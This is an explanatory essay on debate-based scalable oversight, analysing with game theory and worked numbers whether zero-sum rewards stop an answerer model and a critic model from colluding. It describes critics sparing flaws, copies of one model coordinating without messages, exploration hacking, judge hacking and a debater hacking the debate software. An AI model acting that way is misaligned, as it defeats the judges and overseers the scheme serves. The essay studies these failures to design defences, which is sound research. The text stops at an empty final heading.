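# Zero-sum rewards between answerer and critic as a defense against collusion

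## The answerer, the critic and the ways a flaw can go unreported

Developers training an AI model need to tell its good outputs from its bad ones, but on hard questions a human reader, or a weaker model standing in for one, can't always do that. A long proof may contain a single wrong step that the reader would never find. Scalable oversight is the problem of rewarding a system correctly when its work exceeds what its supervisors can check. One family of proposals adds a second model. An answerer proposes an answer, a critic looks for flaws in it, and a judge (a human or another model) reads both and sets the reward. Papers also call the answerer the generator, proposer, prover or Alice, and they often call the critic Bob. This critic is unrelated to the value function called a critic in reinforcement learning.

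The judge gains from the arrangement if recognising a flaw is easier than finding one. Marie_DB makes this case in a discussion of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Marie_DB co-wrote at the UK's AI Security Institute. The 2025 paper outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained this way is safe. Marie_DB argues that human judges in a debate see criticisms that they probably could not have come up with themselves but can still assess, and describes the assumption behind this only as plausible.

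The judge also depends on the critic to report what it finds. In practice the critic is often the same model as the answerer, running under a different prompt, and a model might go easy on its own copy. Sparing means that the critic leaves out a flaw it could have reported. Collusion is any joint conduct against the judge, including sparing, that serves an interest of both roles, whether or not the two copies exchange messages. The standard remedy is a zero-sum reward, under which every flaw the judge accepts lowers the answerer's reward by exactly as much as it raises the critic's. How well this works depends on why the critic left out the flaw, and there is more than one possible reason.

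### The debate proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. A person can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they go well. For harder tasks, where the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to detect, the paper describes a system that both gives answers and points out their flaws. A reported flaw may itself be mistaken, so someone has to be able to challenge the report, then challenge that challenge, and so on, which makes the process a debate.

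"AI safety via debate" describes a game in which two agents see a question, each states an answer (possibly the same one), they take turns making short statements, and a human decides who won. Each agent maximises its own probability of winning. The hope that honest answers will win rests on an empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." An answerer and a critic play a two-move version of this game, in which one side answers and the other only objects.

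The authors use complexity theory to show what the objection adds. Replace the judge by a fast procedure H that returns 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". With an answerer alone, the judge accepts if there is some answer x to the question q with H(q, x) = 1. This is the class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. With a critic the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, the answerer has an answer x that survives every objection y. This puts the game one level higher, in a class called Σ₂P. Let the two sides alternate for a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question, and optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE, everything that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

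This is only an analogy, since no real model plays optimally. A single critic gives only one y, so the "for every y" condition holds only if the critic produces a refuting objection whenever one exists. If the critic withholds that objection to spare the answerer, the condition no longer holds, and the judge has to check the answerer unaided.

One of the paper's examples shows this over more than two moves. The question is how many primes lie below some enormous number. The judge can test whether one number is prime but cannot count all the primes in the range. The answerer states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the critic says which. The answerer then splits that half, and the process repeats until one number remains for the judge to test. If the critic deliberately picks a half with a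 correct count at any stage, the false total stands and the judge cannot tell.

The paper's only experiment with machine players does not bear on collusion, because neither player was a trained model that could have learned to go easy on its opponent. Two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels the players revealed. With six pixels, the judge was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when the players chose them in debate. A search algorithm played both sides, with one side assigned the truth and the other a lie.

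Irving and colleagues discuss collusion between debaters only briefly. They mention it by name when they consider rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly. They object that nobody can define honesty in advance for such a reward, so the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. They want an adversarial game because their method relies on one debater exposing the other's mistakes. They add that letting debaters remember earlier debates would not change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum.

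The paper allows for one joint victory outside the rules, in which a sufficiently strong debater hacks the debate software so that the game stops being zero-sum and both sides win forever. It responds that the other debater could win by pointing out the attempt, but admits some unease about this response. That unease seems right, because the response assumes the other debater would prefer an ordinary win now to winning forever in a rigged game.

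The same paper applies the idea to amplification, a related scheme that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in the same year. In amplification, a human breaks a question into subquestions, the model answers each, the human combines the answers into a full answer, and the model trains on the result. To save human time, developers also train modules to break up questions and combine answers, so the system has an Answerer, a Questioner and a Checker. In the basic version, all three learn from examples. Irving and colleagues suggest training the Questioner adversarially instead, so that its subquestions help the Checker expose inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. The Questioner then acts as a critic, and no human has to think of questions that would expose a lie. A critic in amplification can score the choice of subquestions as well as the answers, and it needs to do both because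 badly chosen subquestions can lead to a wrong conclusion even when each is answered correctly.

### What each role earns

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to the same prompt, a scoring rule gives each a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its weights) to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less so. This repeats over many prompts. The algorithm reinforces only responses the model has produced, so a good response that never appears among the samples has no effect on training.

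Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a current form of the payoff in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, and the judge was a weaker model that they never updated. They sample the judge's verdict eight times. The answerer's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r, so if six of the eight favour the answerer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The rewards add up to one rather than zero, but the equilibria are the same as in a strict zero-sum game. The 2018 paper suggested a score a between −1 and 1 for one side and −a for the other, and setting a = 2r − 1 converts one scheme into the other. Kenton and colleagues also deduct points for overlong critiques and badly formatted output, so the sum is not always exactly one, but neither deduction gives the answerer and critic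 an incentive to agree.

In a small example with made-up votes, the answerer claims to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from zero up. A judge who tries a few values will probably find only primes, because the formula gives primes from n = 0 to n = 39. Suppose that without an objection the judge would accept the proof in seven of eight verdicts, so the answerer would get 0.875 and the critic 0.125. The critic then points out that n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The judge can check that multiplication and now accepts the proof in only one of eight verdicts, so the rewards swap. The objection moves 0.75 from the answerer to the critic, which is the amount the critic would have given up by not reporting the flaw.

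The formula rewards a false objection just as much as a true one if the judge believes it. In the 2018 game, both debaters could argue for the same answer if it was right. A critic rewarded with 1 − r does not have that option and gains from a rejection even when the answer is correct. Gaining reward through the judge's errors is called judge hacking, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists preventing it as an open challenge. Judge hacking is the opposite failure to sparing, and it complicates any test of the reward scheme, because a critic that objects more often is not necessarily reporting more real flaws.

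### One set of weights in both roles

Kenton and colleagues train a single model to play both roles and use the prompt to set which one it plays. The model answers in roughly half of each training batch and criticises in the other half, and both halves update the same weights. In each role it reasons privately before it writes, so the critic sees the finished solution but not the reasoning behind it.

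Using the same weights for the answerer and the critic halves the memory the models need. It is also the easy way to match their strength. Irving and colleagues point out that debate needs opponents of about equal strength, since an answerer that is much too strong could lie in ways that the critic cannot refute. Self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, also had an impressive record in Go, chess and the video game Dota 2 by 2018. It provides its own curriculum, because each side's task gets harder as the other improves. Kenton and colleagues mention a drawback, which is that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning.

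"AI safety via debate" (2018) presents shared weights only as an advantage. It even proposes letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which should make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though perhaps not to refute. This is a fair argument for sharing weights, since a critic built like the answerer is well placed to recognize what the answerer is doing.

A critic that discovers a lie may still not report it. If the model has some aim that a flawed answer serves, both copies have that aim. They could act on it without communicating, because each could reason that the other, being the same model, will make the same decision. UK AISI raise a similar possibility about separate runs of one system after deployment, which might coordinate "acausally", without exchanging messages, and the idea applies readily to two roles in one debate. Copies also have the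 same training, so they probably share many habits and gaps in knowledge.

### Why a critic might say nothing

A critic may fail to report a flaw in an answer for different reasons. The judge sees the same transcript whatever the cause, but a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another.

The critic may know about the flaw and share the answerer's interest in hiding it. A badly designed reward is enough to create that shared interest, without any scheme between the two. In *PROVE* (2026), a study of collusion between language-model agents, the same weights do the work and review it, and both roles are rewarded when the work is accepted. The path into collusion begins when the reviewer rejects a piece of work and receives feedback that its verdict was wrong. It then writes a reflection that relaxes its own rule, and it accepts in the next episode. Because acceptance is rewarded, the lax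 verdict repeats.

An unreported flaw is more worrying when the model has aims of its own that would be served by getting certain false answers past its overseers. Marie_DB is "definitely also worried" about debaters colluding to deceive the judge, but argues that a debater who withholds a flaw is passing up a strategy that would have brought it more reward. This is the basic argument for zero-sum rewards, and it depends on training finding the higher-reward strategy. A model might avoid ever trying that strategy so that training cannot reinforce it, which is called exploration hacking. UK AISI want guarantees against this and say they do not yet know how to get them.

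A critic can also defer out of habit, with nothing to gain from it. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, which suggests that the reward can weaken this habit. This requires that some of the critiques sampled during training object. If they all concede, they earn about the same reward, so training doesn't push the critic toward objecting. Irving and colleagues also worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest and lose the ability to point out lies, until one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

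The critic may also have a blind spot, a kind of flaw that it cannot detect however much it is rewarded for doing so. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on code and logic problems in which the judge could see all the relevant information. Debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. Shared weights make flaws harder for the critic to detect, since the misconception that led the answerer into an error may well lead the critic to approve it. UK AISI also describe "obfuscated arguments", false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate with the computing power it has. A second critic of similar strength would not solve this problem. Reward can make a critic search harder and, over a long training run, search better, but it cannot elicit an objection that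 the model is unable to produce.

Irving and colleagues argued for a zero-sum game as protection against the answerer and critic's shared interest. With rewards of r and 1 − r, no verdict gives both roles more, so the reward itself gives them no reason to collude. Their argument did not address deference or blind spots, and a reward that ended collusion could leave both unchanged. The reward therefore needs testing against all three causes of unreported flaws, with separate evidence for each.

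## What game theory says a zero-sum payoff rules out

Suppose the critic has found a real flaw and can explain it to the judge. The answerer's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. In this invented example, if the critic reports the flaw, the answerer gets 0.2 and the critic gets 0.8. If the critic stays silent, the answerer gets 0.9 and the critic gets 0.1. Silence moves 0.7 from the critic to the answerer, and their total stays at 1. A critic that maximizes only its own reward will therefore report the flaw, and the answerer would have to give up its entire gain to make up the critic's loss from staying silent.

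Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked on debate, said in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that a debater's win is evidence for its answer only if the opponent plays reasonably and brings up all the relevant criticisms. Two players who wanted to cheat the judge might look for an equilibrium that suits them both, a secret signal, or a long-running exchange of favours. None of these can raise both players' rewards when their payoffs are exactly opposed, and the proofs are short.

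### Every equilibrium pays the same

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. Many games have several equilibria, some of them better for everyone than others, so the players can gain by settling on a good one together. They can't do this in two-player zero-sum games, because all equilibria have the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020) uses this standard fact as a starting point.

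Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the answerer the same payoff. If the answerer earns v in one equilibrium and w in another, the critic's strategy in the first holds the answerer to at most v, whatever the answerer does. The answerer's strategy in the second secures at least w, whatever the critic does. When these two strategies are played against each other, the answerer must get at least w and at most v, so w can't exceed v. Swapping the equilibria shows that v can't exceed w either, so the two payoffs are equal.

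MacQueen (2023) notes in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* that adding a constant to each player's payoff leaves the game strategically identical, so this result also covers rewards of r and 1 − r.

The value of the game fixes what the players earn but leaves some freedom in how the critic behaves. Suppose the answerer can choose between the flawed answer and a sound one that earns it 0.7 whatever the critic does. Against a critic that always reports, the flawed answer earns 0.2, so the answerer gives the sound one and the value of the game is 0.7. A critic that would spare half of all flaws also fits an equilibrium, because the flawed answer would then earn 0.55 on average, which is still less than 0.7. The critic could spare up to five flaws in seven before the answerer had a reason to switch. It loses no reward by being this lenient, because the answerer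 never gives the flawed answer.

Game theorists usually exclude such cases by requiring each strategy to be optimal even in situations that never come up in equilibrium. Training doesn't enforce this, because it adjusts a critic only on the answers the critic sees. A critic paired with a careful answerer could therefore respond badly to the kinds of answers it never sees, and training would not correct this.

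### Shared signals

Two copies of one model are well placed to coordinate, because both could notice the same phrase in a question and interpret it the same way. The matching concept in game theory is a correlated equilibrium, in which an outside source draws a pair of recommendations, each player sees its own, and neither gains by disobeying. In many games this helps everyone. For example, two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment do better with a traffic light than by guessing what the other will do.

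A shared signal doesn't help two players with opposed payoffs. *Correlated optimin* (2026) includes a proof that every correlated equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game pays v, the value of the game, to one player and −v to the other. Each player can ignore the signal and use the strategy that guarantees it this payoff, so the answerer gets at least v and the critic at least −v. Those amounts add up to zero, so neither player can get more.

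In the running example, suppose a certain phrase means "give the flawed answer, and let it pass". The critic gets 0.1 for following this signal and 0.8 for reporting the flaw, so the signal only helps it know when to look for one.

MacQueen covers a weaker kind of agreement, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which each player must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. That leaves fewer ways to deviate, so more arrangements count as equilibria. Even then, if the players drop the signal and each plays its own average strategy independently, the result is a Nash equilibrium. More generally, if no player can gain more than ε by abandoning the signal, none can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the independent strategies.

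The coarse version matters because when several no-regret algorithms play each other, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. An algorithm is no-regret if its long-run average reward comes close to what the best single fixed strategy would have earned in hindsight. By MacQueen's result, the average play in a two-player zero-sum game then approaches a Nash equilibrium too. Two no-regret learners therefore can't settle, on average, into a pattern that gives both of them more than the value. It's much less clear that training a language model counts as no-regret learning, especially when one set of weights learns both roles.

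The argument also assumes that the answerer and critic have similar beliefs about the judge. Two people who bet against each other on a horse race have exactly opposed payoffs, yet both are willing to bet because they disagree about the odds. An answerer and a critic could likewise both prefer silence if the critic was much more pessimistic about the judge than the answerer. If the critic expected only 0.05 from reporting, it would take the 0.1 for silence, and the answerer would prefer that too. Copies with the same weights will probably have similar expectations of the judge, so using copies strengthens the defense in this one respect.

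### Favours over many rounds

Rivals who collude without an agreement usually do so through repeated interaction. For example, suppose two petrol stations each set a high or a low price every day. If both charge the high price, each earns 5, and if both charge the low price, each earns 1. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 and its rival earns nothing. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

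Over many days, each station can keep its price high and switch to the low price for good if the other ever undercuts it. Undercutting then brings in an extra 4 today but loses 4 on every later day. A station that gives each day at least half the weight of the day before will keep its price high. Economists call this tacit collusion because the owners never need to speak to each other.

Folk theorems describe which payoffs players can sustain in a repeated game. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (2020) gives a version, adapted from the game theorist Robert Aumann, for games that go on forever. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to. Every equilibrium gives each player at least its floor. Conversely, any mixture of the one-round payoffs that gives both players at least their floors is the outcome of some equilibrium,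 and the players can reach it with strategies that a computer could carry out. The petrol stations have floors of 1 each, or 2 in total, and can earn 10 together, so they have 8 to gain by colluding.

In a two-player zero-sum game with value v, the answerer can guarantee itself an expected payoff of at least v, and the critic can guarantee itself at least −v. Because the two payoffs always sum to zero, (v, −v) is the only pair that gives both players at least what they can guarantee. Repeating the game therefore adds no new equilibrium payoffs per round.

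The same thing happens when two models take turns answering and criticising. Suppose every answer has a flaw and the models agree not to report each other's flaws. Each earns 0.9 when it answers and 0.1 when it criticises, an average of 0.5. If they report every flaw instead, each earns 0.2 and then 0.8, which also averages 0.5. A model that breaks the agreement while its partner keeps it earns 0.9 for answering and 0.8 for criticising, an average of 0.85. Its partner can retaliate only by going back to reporting flaws, which leaves both averaging 0.5, the same as under the agreement. The threat of retaliation that keeps petrol prices high therefore doesn't deter a model from breaking the agreement.

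None of this carries over to three players. *On Nash Equilibrium and Evolutionarily Stable States* (2014) has an example with two suspects and the police, whose payoffs always add up to zero. In a single round, the only equilibrium gives the suspects −3 each and the police 6. If the game repeats forever, the suspects do better by cooperating with each other, whatever the police choose. This is possible because the suspects' combined payoff can rise if the police's falls. A developer who divided a fixed reward among one answerer and two critics would have the same problem, since the answerer and one critic could gain together while the other critic lost. Training the judge for reward would also add a third player.

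### When the hidden flaw is worth something outside the game

So far the players have wanted only reward. Now suppose each role also values the flaw staying hidden at b, in the same units as reward. The flawed answer might be code with a weakness that the model would like to see in use. If the critic reports the flaw, the payoffs are still 0.2 for the answerer and 0.8 for the critic. If the critic doesn't report it, they become 0.9 + b for the answerer and 0.1 + b for the critic.

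A critic that considers only its own payoff compares 0.8 with 0.1 + b and still reports the flaw as long as b is below 0.7. A developer can widen this safety margin, for example by doubling all the rewards, which raises the threshold to 1.4.

An answerer and critic that pool their interests compare their total payoffs instead. The total is 1 if the critic reports the flaw and 1 + 2b if it doesn't, so the pair prefers not reporting for any b above zero. Doubling the rewards doesn't change this preference, because the pair's combined reward is the same whether or not the critic reports the flaw.

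There are cases in between. Let the critic count the answerer's payoff at a fraction α of its own, so that α = 0 is a purely selfish critic and α = 1 is full pooling. Then sparing is better for the critic when

b > 0.7 × (1 − α)/(1 + α).

At α = 0 this gives 0.7, and at α = 1 it gives zero. A critic that weights the answerer's payoff half as much as its own already switches at about 0.23. So the protection depends heavily on how much weight one copy gives the other's payoff, which the zero-sum reward does not control.

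The 0.7 is also specific to this flaw, because it is the amount by which the critic's objection moves the judge. If a flaw is subtle and explaining it lowers the answerer's reward only from 0.9 to 0.8, the critic gives up just 0.1 by staying silent, and any b above 0.1 is enough to keep it silent. This is a problem for the defense because judges most need a critic's help with subtle flaws.

### The supervisor who takes a bribe

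Economists have studied a similar problem inside firms. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (a 1985 working paper, published in 1986), Tirole argued that coalitions within an organization can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication. In his model, an owner can't observe how productive a worker is and hires a supervisor to find out. A supervisor who finds evidence can show it to the owner or hide it, and the worker can pay the supervisor to hide it.

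The bribe succeeds if the worker gains more from the supervisor's silence than the supervisor loses by staying silent, after allowing for the difficulty of paying in secret. To prevent it, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

A zero-sum reward meets this condition exactly. In the running example, the answerer would give up at most 0.7 for the critic's silence, and the critic would need at least 0.7 to stay silent, so no bribe leaves both better off. If the developer instead gave the critic a bonus of only 0.3 for an accepted flaw, while the answerer still lost 0.7, any bribe between 0.3 and 0.7 would benefit both.

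The outside interest b again makes it possible for a bribe to benefit both players. The answerer now gains 0.7 + b from the critic's silence, while the critic loses only 0.7 − b by staying silent. With b at 0.1, any bribe between 0.6 and 0.8 works. Two entirely selfish players who could make such payments would therefore behave just like the pair that pools its interests, and would leave the flaw unreported for any b above zero.

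Copies of a model have no money, and the answerer can't give the critic part of its reward, so a bribe would need a substitute. One substitute is a favour in a later round. The exchange of favours described above was worthless because both models averaged 0.5 with or without it. Once they value the hidden flaws, sparing gives each of them 0.5 + b on average, so both gain by keeping the agreement. This would require the model to carry a plan from one training episode to another, or at least to act as if it had one. The other substitute is an aim shared between copies. If the critic treats the answerer's gains as its own, it needs no payment.

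In *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*, a later paper on Tirole's model, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort consider a supervisor who is indifferent between a gamble and a sure payment of the same average size. The owner could let this supervisor keep whatever profit the firm makes, and the supervisor would then bear the full cost of hiding anything. With a supervisor who dislikes risk, the owner has to settle for a weaker incentive, because keeping all the profit would expose the supervisor to too much risk.

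The critic's reward of 1 − r looks a lot like the first of these contracts, and risk aversion probably matters less for a model trained to maximise average reward. But a supervisor who keeps the profit bears the real damage from a hidden flaw, while the critic only loses a verdict. If the judge can't follow the objection, the critic has almost nothing at stake, however much harm the flaw would do.

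Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the worker pays the supervisor to stop looking before there is any evidence to hide. They show that the owner can ignore this second kind of collusion if supervision is likely to turn up information at low cost.

A critic, too, has a weaker incentive to look for flaws than to report the ones it has found. If one answer in twenty has a flaw that the critic could find, checking every answer earns it an average of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 per answer. The critic therefore does better by not checking if its reasoning is penalized by more than that, even without collusion. A penalty on the length of the written critique doesn't have this effect, because the critic can still search without being penalized.

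### How a payoff stops being zero-sum

Kenton and colleagues, for example, deduct reward for excess length and format errors. They limit critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the length deduction is proportional to the excess. A format error in a player's private reasoning replaces its whole reward with −1. A critic that would have earned 0.8 can therefore end up with −1, while the answerer still gets 0.2 and none of what the critic lost.

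The format penalty doesn't encourage collusion, because a critic can avoid it equally well whether or not it reports a flaw. The length penalty is also harmless as long as the objection fits within the limit, but when a flaw takes more words to explain, reporting it carries a larger penalty than ignoring it. Any such change encourages collusion if it makes silence better than reporting, either for the critic or for the pair.

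The table shows several changes to the running example. All the numbers are invented, and each pair lists the answerer's payoff first and the critic's second.

| Rule | Flaw reported | Flaw spared | Critic's gain from sparing | Pair's gain from sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain r and 1 − r | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Critic loses 0.3 because the objection is too long | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
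| Both get 0.2 extra if the critic agrees with the answer | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.1, 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Objection leaves the judge undecided, and a draw pays 0.5 each | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Objection leaves the judge undecided, and both get nothing | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A draw is harmless if the players split the same total. But if both get nothing when the judge is undecided, even a selfish critic does better by keeping quiet. The length penalty and the bonus for agreement are less harmful because a selfish critic still reports, but they give the pair a reason to collude even without any outside interest.

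Vojtěch Kovařík argued in 2020 that well-meant changes of this kind are very likely to break debate. Abram Demski's post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes the argument to answer it. Kovařík imagines a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but keep quiet if it means that both sides lose.

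The example works if the 5% gain applies only to debates in which the judge isn't confused. Suppose the debater starts with even odds, a win is worth 1, and a loss or a confused debate is worth 0. If it points out the flaw, it wins 55% of the 90% of debates in which the judge isn't confused. Its expected payoff is 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 it would get by staying silent. If confused debates instead count as draws worth half a win, they add 0.05, and the total of 0.545 makes pointing out the flaw the better choice. If the 5% is a rise in the overall chance of winning, the example works only if the shared penalty is harsher than an ordinary loss.

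Kovařík generalises from this that any departure from fully opposed incentives probably creates a trade-off between exposing the opponent's flaws and protecting the total that the two debaters divide. He suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever humans and being wary of any debate rule that would give them a conflict of interest. Based on the table, his generalisation seems a little too broad, since a format penalty changes the total without favouring silence. It still seems a sensible default because the harmless changes are easy to confuse with the harmful ones.

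### A proposal to give up the zero-sum rule

Demski reached the opposite conclusion from Kovařík. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* he proposes scoring a debate after every turn. A player gets 1 point if its latest statement seems to defeat the previous one, and the opponent loses 2. A player that concedes or fails to convince the judge gets nothing for that turn. The points accumulate, so a player can lose more points the longer it keeps lying.

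The penalty for a defeat is 2 points to give a player that has lost the argument a reason to concede honestly, as Demski wants. The debate stops after any given turn with some probability p. If the penalty were only 1 point, a player whose argument had just failed could gain 1 point by replying dishonestly, and would lose it only if the debate went on long enough for the opponent to answer. The player would gain p points on average. With a penalty of 2, it loses points on average, provided p is below one half.

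The drawback is that every successful objection removes a point from the total. In Demski's example, one AI suggests spending a found $100 bill on a kitten. A second AI objects and proposes doughnuts for the office, the first defeats that objection, and the second concedes. Each ends up with −1, whereas both would have finished with 0 if the second AI had conceded immediately.

Demski acknowledges that the scheme can discourage true objections. A player should challenge a lie only if the challenge is more than twice as likely to succeed as the opponent's dishonest refutation. If the challenge succeeds with probability 0.6 and the opponent refutes it with probability 0.35, the expected score is 0.6 − 2 × 0.35 = −0.1, so the player does better by conceding. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, the expected score would be 0.25 and the player would challenge the lie.

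Demski also compares his game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If a convincing false objection is always available, a player in Demski's game can always gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. The main differences are that the players move in turn and can stop whenever they like. By the folk theorem, two patient players in this kind of game can gain by colluding.

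After discussing it with Rohin Shah in the comments, Demski added a note conceding that he had given little argument for preferring his scoring rule. He had worried that a dishonest player could argue forever. But if convincing lies are always available, the judge can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one under any scoring rule. He also granted that his rule could let the first player lie while the second stays silent to avoid retribution.

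One of his points still holds despite the concession. If researchers had a tool that could detect deceptive reasoning inside a model, they would want to penalise that reasoning. In a zero-sum debate over two different answers, one player is supposed to argue for the worse answer, so such a penalty could stop training from making progress. A critic that earns 1 − r is in a similar position whenever the answer is sound, because it can gain only through a false objection. Penalising it for deliberately false objections would make the payoff non-zero-sum. But the penalty wouldn't reduce the reward for true objections, so if the detector was reliable, it would give the critic no reason to withhold a real flaw.

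### Whether an incentive to defect becomes defection

Commenters on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also disagree about whether collusion is the right thing to worry about. One raises the standard objection to Demski's scoring, that a game that isn't zero-sum may give the debaters an incentive to collude. Another replies that this "over-anthropomorphizes the training process". If developers train a model on the Prisoner's Dilemma myopically, so that each update depends only on the immediate reward for each player's own move, an incentive to defect produces actual defection.

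This is a good argument about ordinary reinforcement learning. The training algorithm compares the rewards for the critic's own responses. If reporting earned 0.8 and sparing earned 0.1, it makes reporting more probable. It doesn't use the pair's total reward, or b, since b isn't part of the reward. Applied to the table, the argument implies that only the critic's own gain from sparing matters. The length penalty and the bonus for agreement would then be tolerable, but the rule that gives both players zero reward when the judge is undecided would still be a mistake.

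This only works, however, if the critic reports some flaws during training. Otherwise the algorithm has no 0.8 to compare with 0.1. Each role's reward also has to shape that role's behaviour without too much interference from the other, which is harder to guarantee when both roles use the same weights. The reply includes the caveat that some training methods don't turn incentives into behaviour like this, and that developers would have to avoid them.

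The reply then makes a larger concession, that the real worry may be an "inner optimizer", a process that arises inside the model during training and pursues its own goal. Such a model could understand the game and decide how to play it, much as the greedy humans in Kovařík's test would. The pair's gain from sparing would then matter too. Under a plain zero-sum reward that gain is zero, so the reward gives the model no reason to collude, but any outside interest that both copies share would be enough to make collusion worthwhile.

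The two positions are compatible because the argument from myopic training is about what the algorithm reinforces, while the worry about an inner optimizer is about what a model might do with a goal the algorithm failed to remove. A zero-sum reward is useful in both cases, but it can't remove such a goal. The reply leaves that problem to "more general anti-inner-optimizer technology", without suggesting what that would be.

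## What happens when one set of weights learns both roles

The argument from myopic training treats the critic as a learner that responds to its own reward, but when the answerer and critic share weights, there is only one learner. Whether training still pushes the critic to report flaws depends on how the training code matches rewards to words.

### The update for two roles

Suppose the model writes an answer x to a question q and then, under the critic's prompt, a critique y. For each text, the trainer computes the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that text's probability fastest. This direction is written ∇ log π, where π is the probability of the text. Policy-gradient training multiplies each direction by a reward and adds the results to the weights.

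Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. Their update has one term for each player, and each term contains only that player's reward. For an answerer and a critic it becomes

r · ∇ log π(x | q, answerer) + (1 − r) · ∇ log π(y | q, x, critic).

Both terms change the same weights, but the critique's term contains only the critic's reward. In the running example, a critique that reports the flaw earns 0.8 and one that omits it earns 0.1. The critique's term therefore pushes the critic toward reporting the flaw, just as it would if the critic had its own weights.

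A programmer might add the two rewards together because one model earns both. The sum is r + (1 − r) = 1 whatever the critic writes, so ∇ log π is multiplied by 1 for every text. The probabilities of all possible critiques add up to one, so they can't all rise, and the average of ∇ log π over the critiques the model might write is exactly zero. On average, training therefore no longer pushes the model toward reporting or toward better answers.

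When one model plays both roles in a zero-sum game, its total expected reward is constant, so the gradient of that total is zero. Self-play works only because the trainer doesn't follow this gradient. It improves each role's reward while treating the other role's behaviour as fixed, even though the same weights produce both.

The notation can hide this distinction. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, describes shared-weight training as following the gradient of the sum of their objectives. In its formal game those objectives are exact opposites, so implementing the formula literally would give a gradient of zero. The paper's trainer avoids this by applying each role's reward only to the words that role wrote.

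A worse mistake would be to update all the weights to increase the answerer's reward, including through their effect on the critiques. The critique's factor would then be r, which is 0.9 when the critic doesn't report the flaw and 0.2 when it does, so the update would train the critic not to report it.

### One update in numbers

Take a critic that can only report or spare, and suppose it currently reports 20% of the time. One number describes it, the log-odds of reporting, which is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. The trainer samples ten critiques of the same flawed answer, and two of them report the flaw. For such a critic, ∇ log π is +0.8 for a report and −0.2 for sparing. With the critic's own reward, the average update is

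(2 × 0.8 × 0.8 − 8 × 0.1 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.112.

A step size of 1 raises the log-odds to −1.274 and the critic's chance of reporting to 21.9%. The table gives the same update for other choices of reward.

| Reward attached to the critique | If it reports | If it spares | Change in log-odds | New chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's own | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.112 | 21.9% |
| The critic's plus half the answerer's | 0.9 | 0.55 | +0.056 | 20.9% |
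| The sum of both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20.0% |
| The answerer's | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.112 | 18.3% |

Adding α times the answerer's reward leaves 1 − α of the push, so adding half the reward halves the push. This α has the same role as the weight a critic might place on the answerer's payoff, except that the programmer sets it.

Summed rewards leave the log-odds unchanged only on average. A batch with three reports would raise them by 0.1 and a batch with only one would lower them by 0.1, so the critic would drift at random.

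Pooling does more damage when the rewards don't quite add up to a constant. Suppose the critic receives a 0.3 penalty because its objection is too long. With its own reward, it still gets 0.5 for reporting and 0.1 for sparing, so the update moves it toward reporting by 0.064. With summed rewards, it gets 0.7 for reporting and 1 for sparing, so the update moves it toward sparing by 0.048. Because pooled credit depends on the pair's gain from sparing rather than the critic's own, a small departure from zero-sum can teach the critic to collude even when a selfish critic would still report.

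### Pooling as a way to teach cooperation

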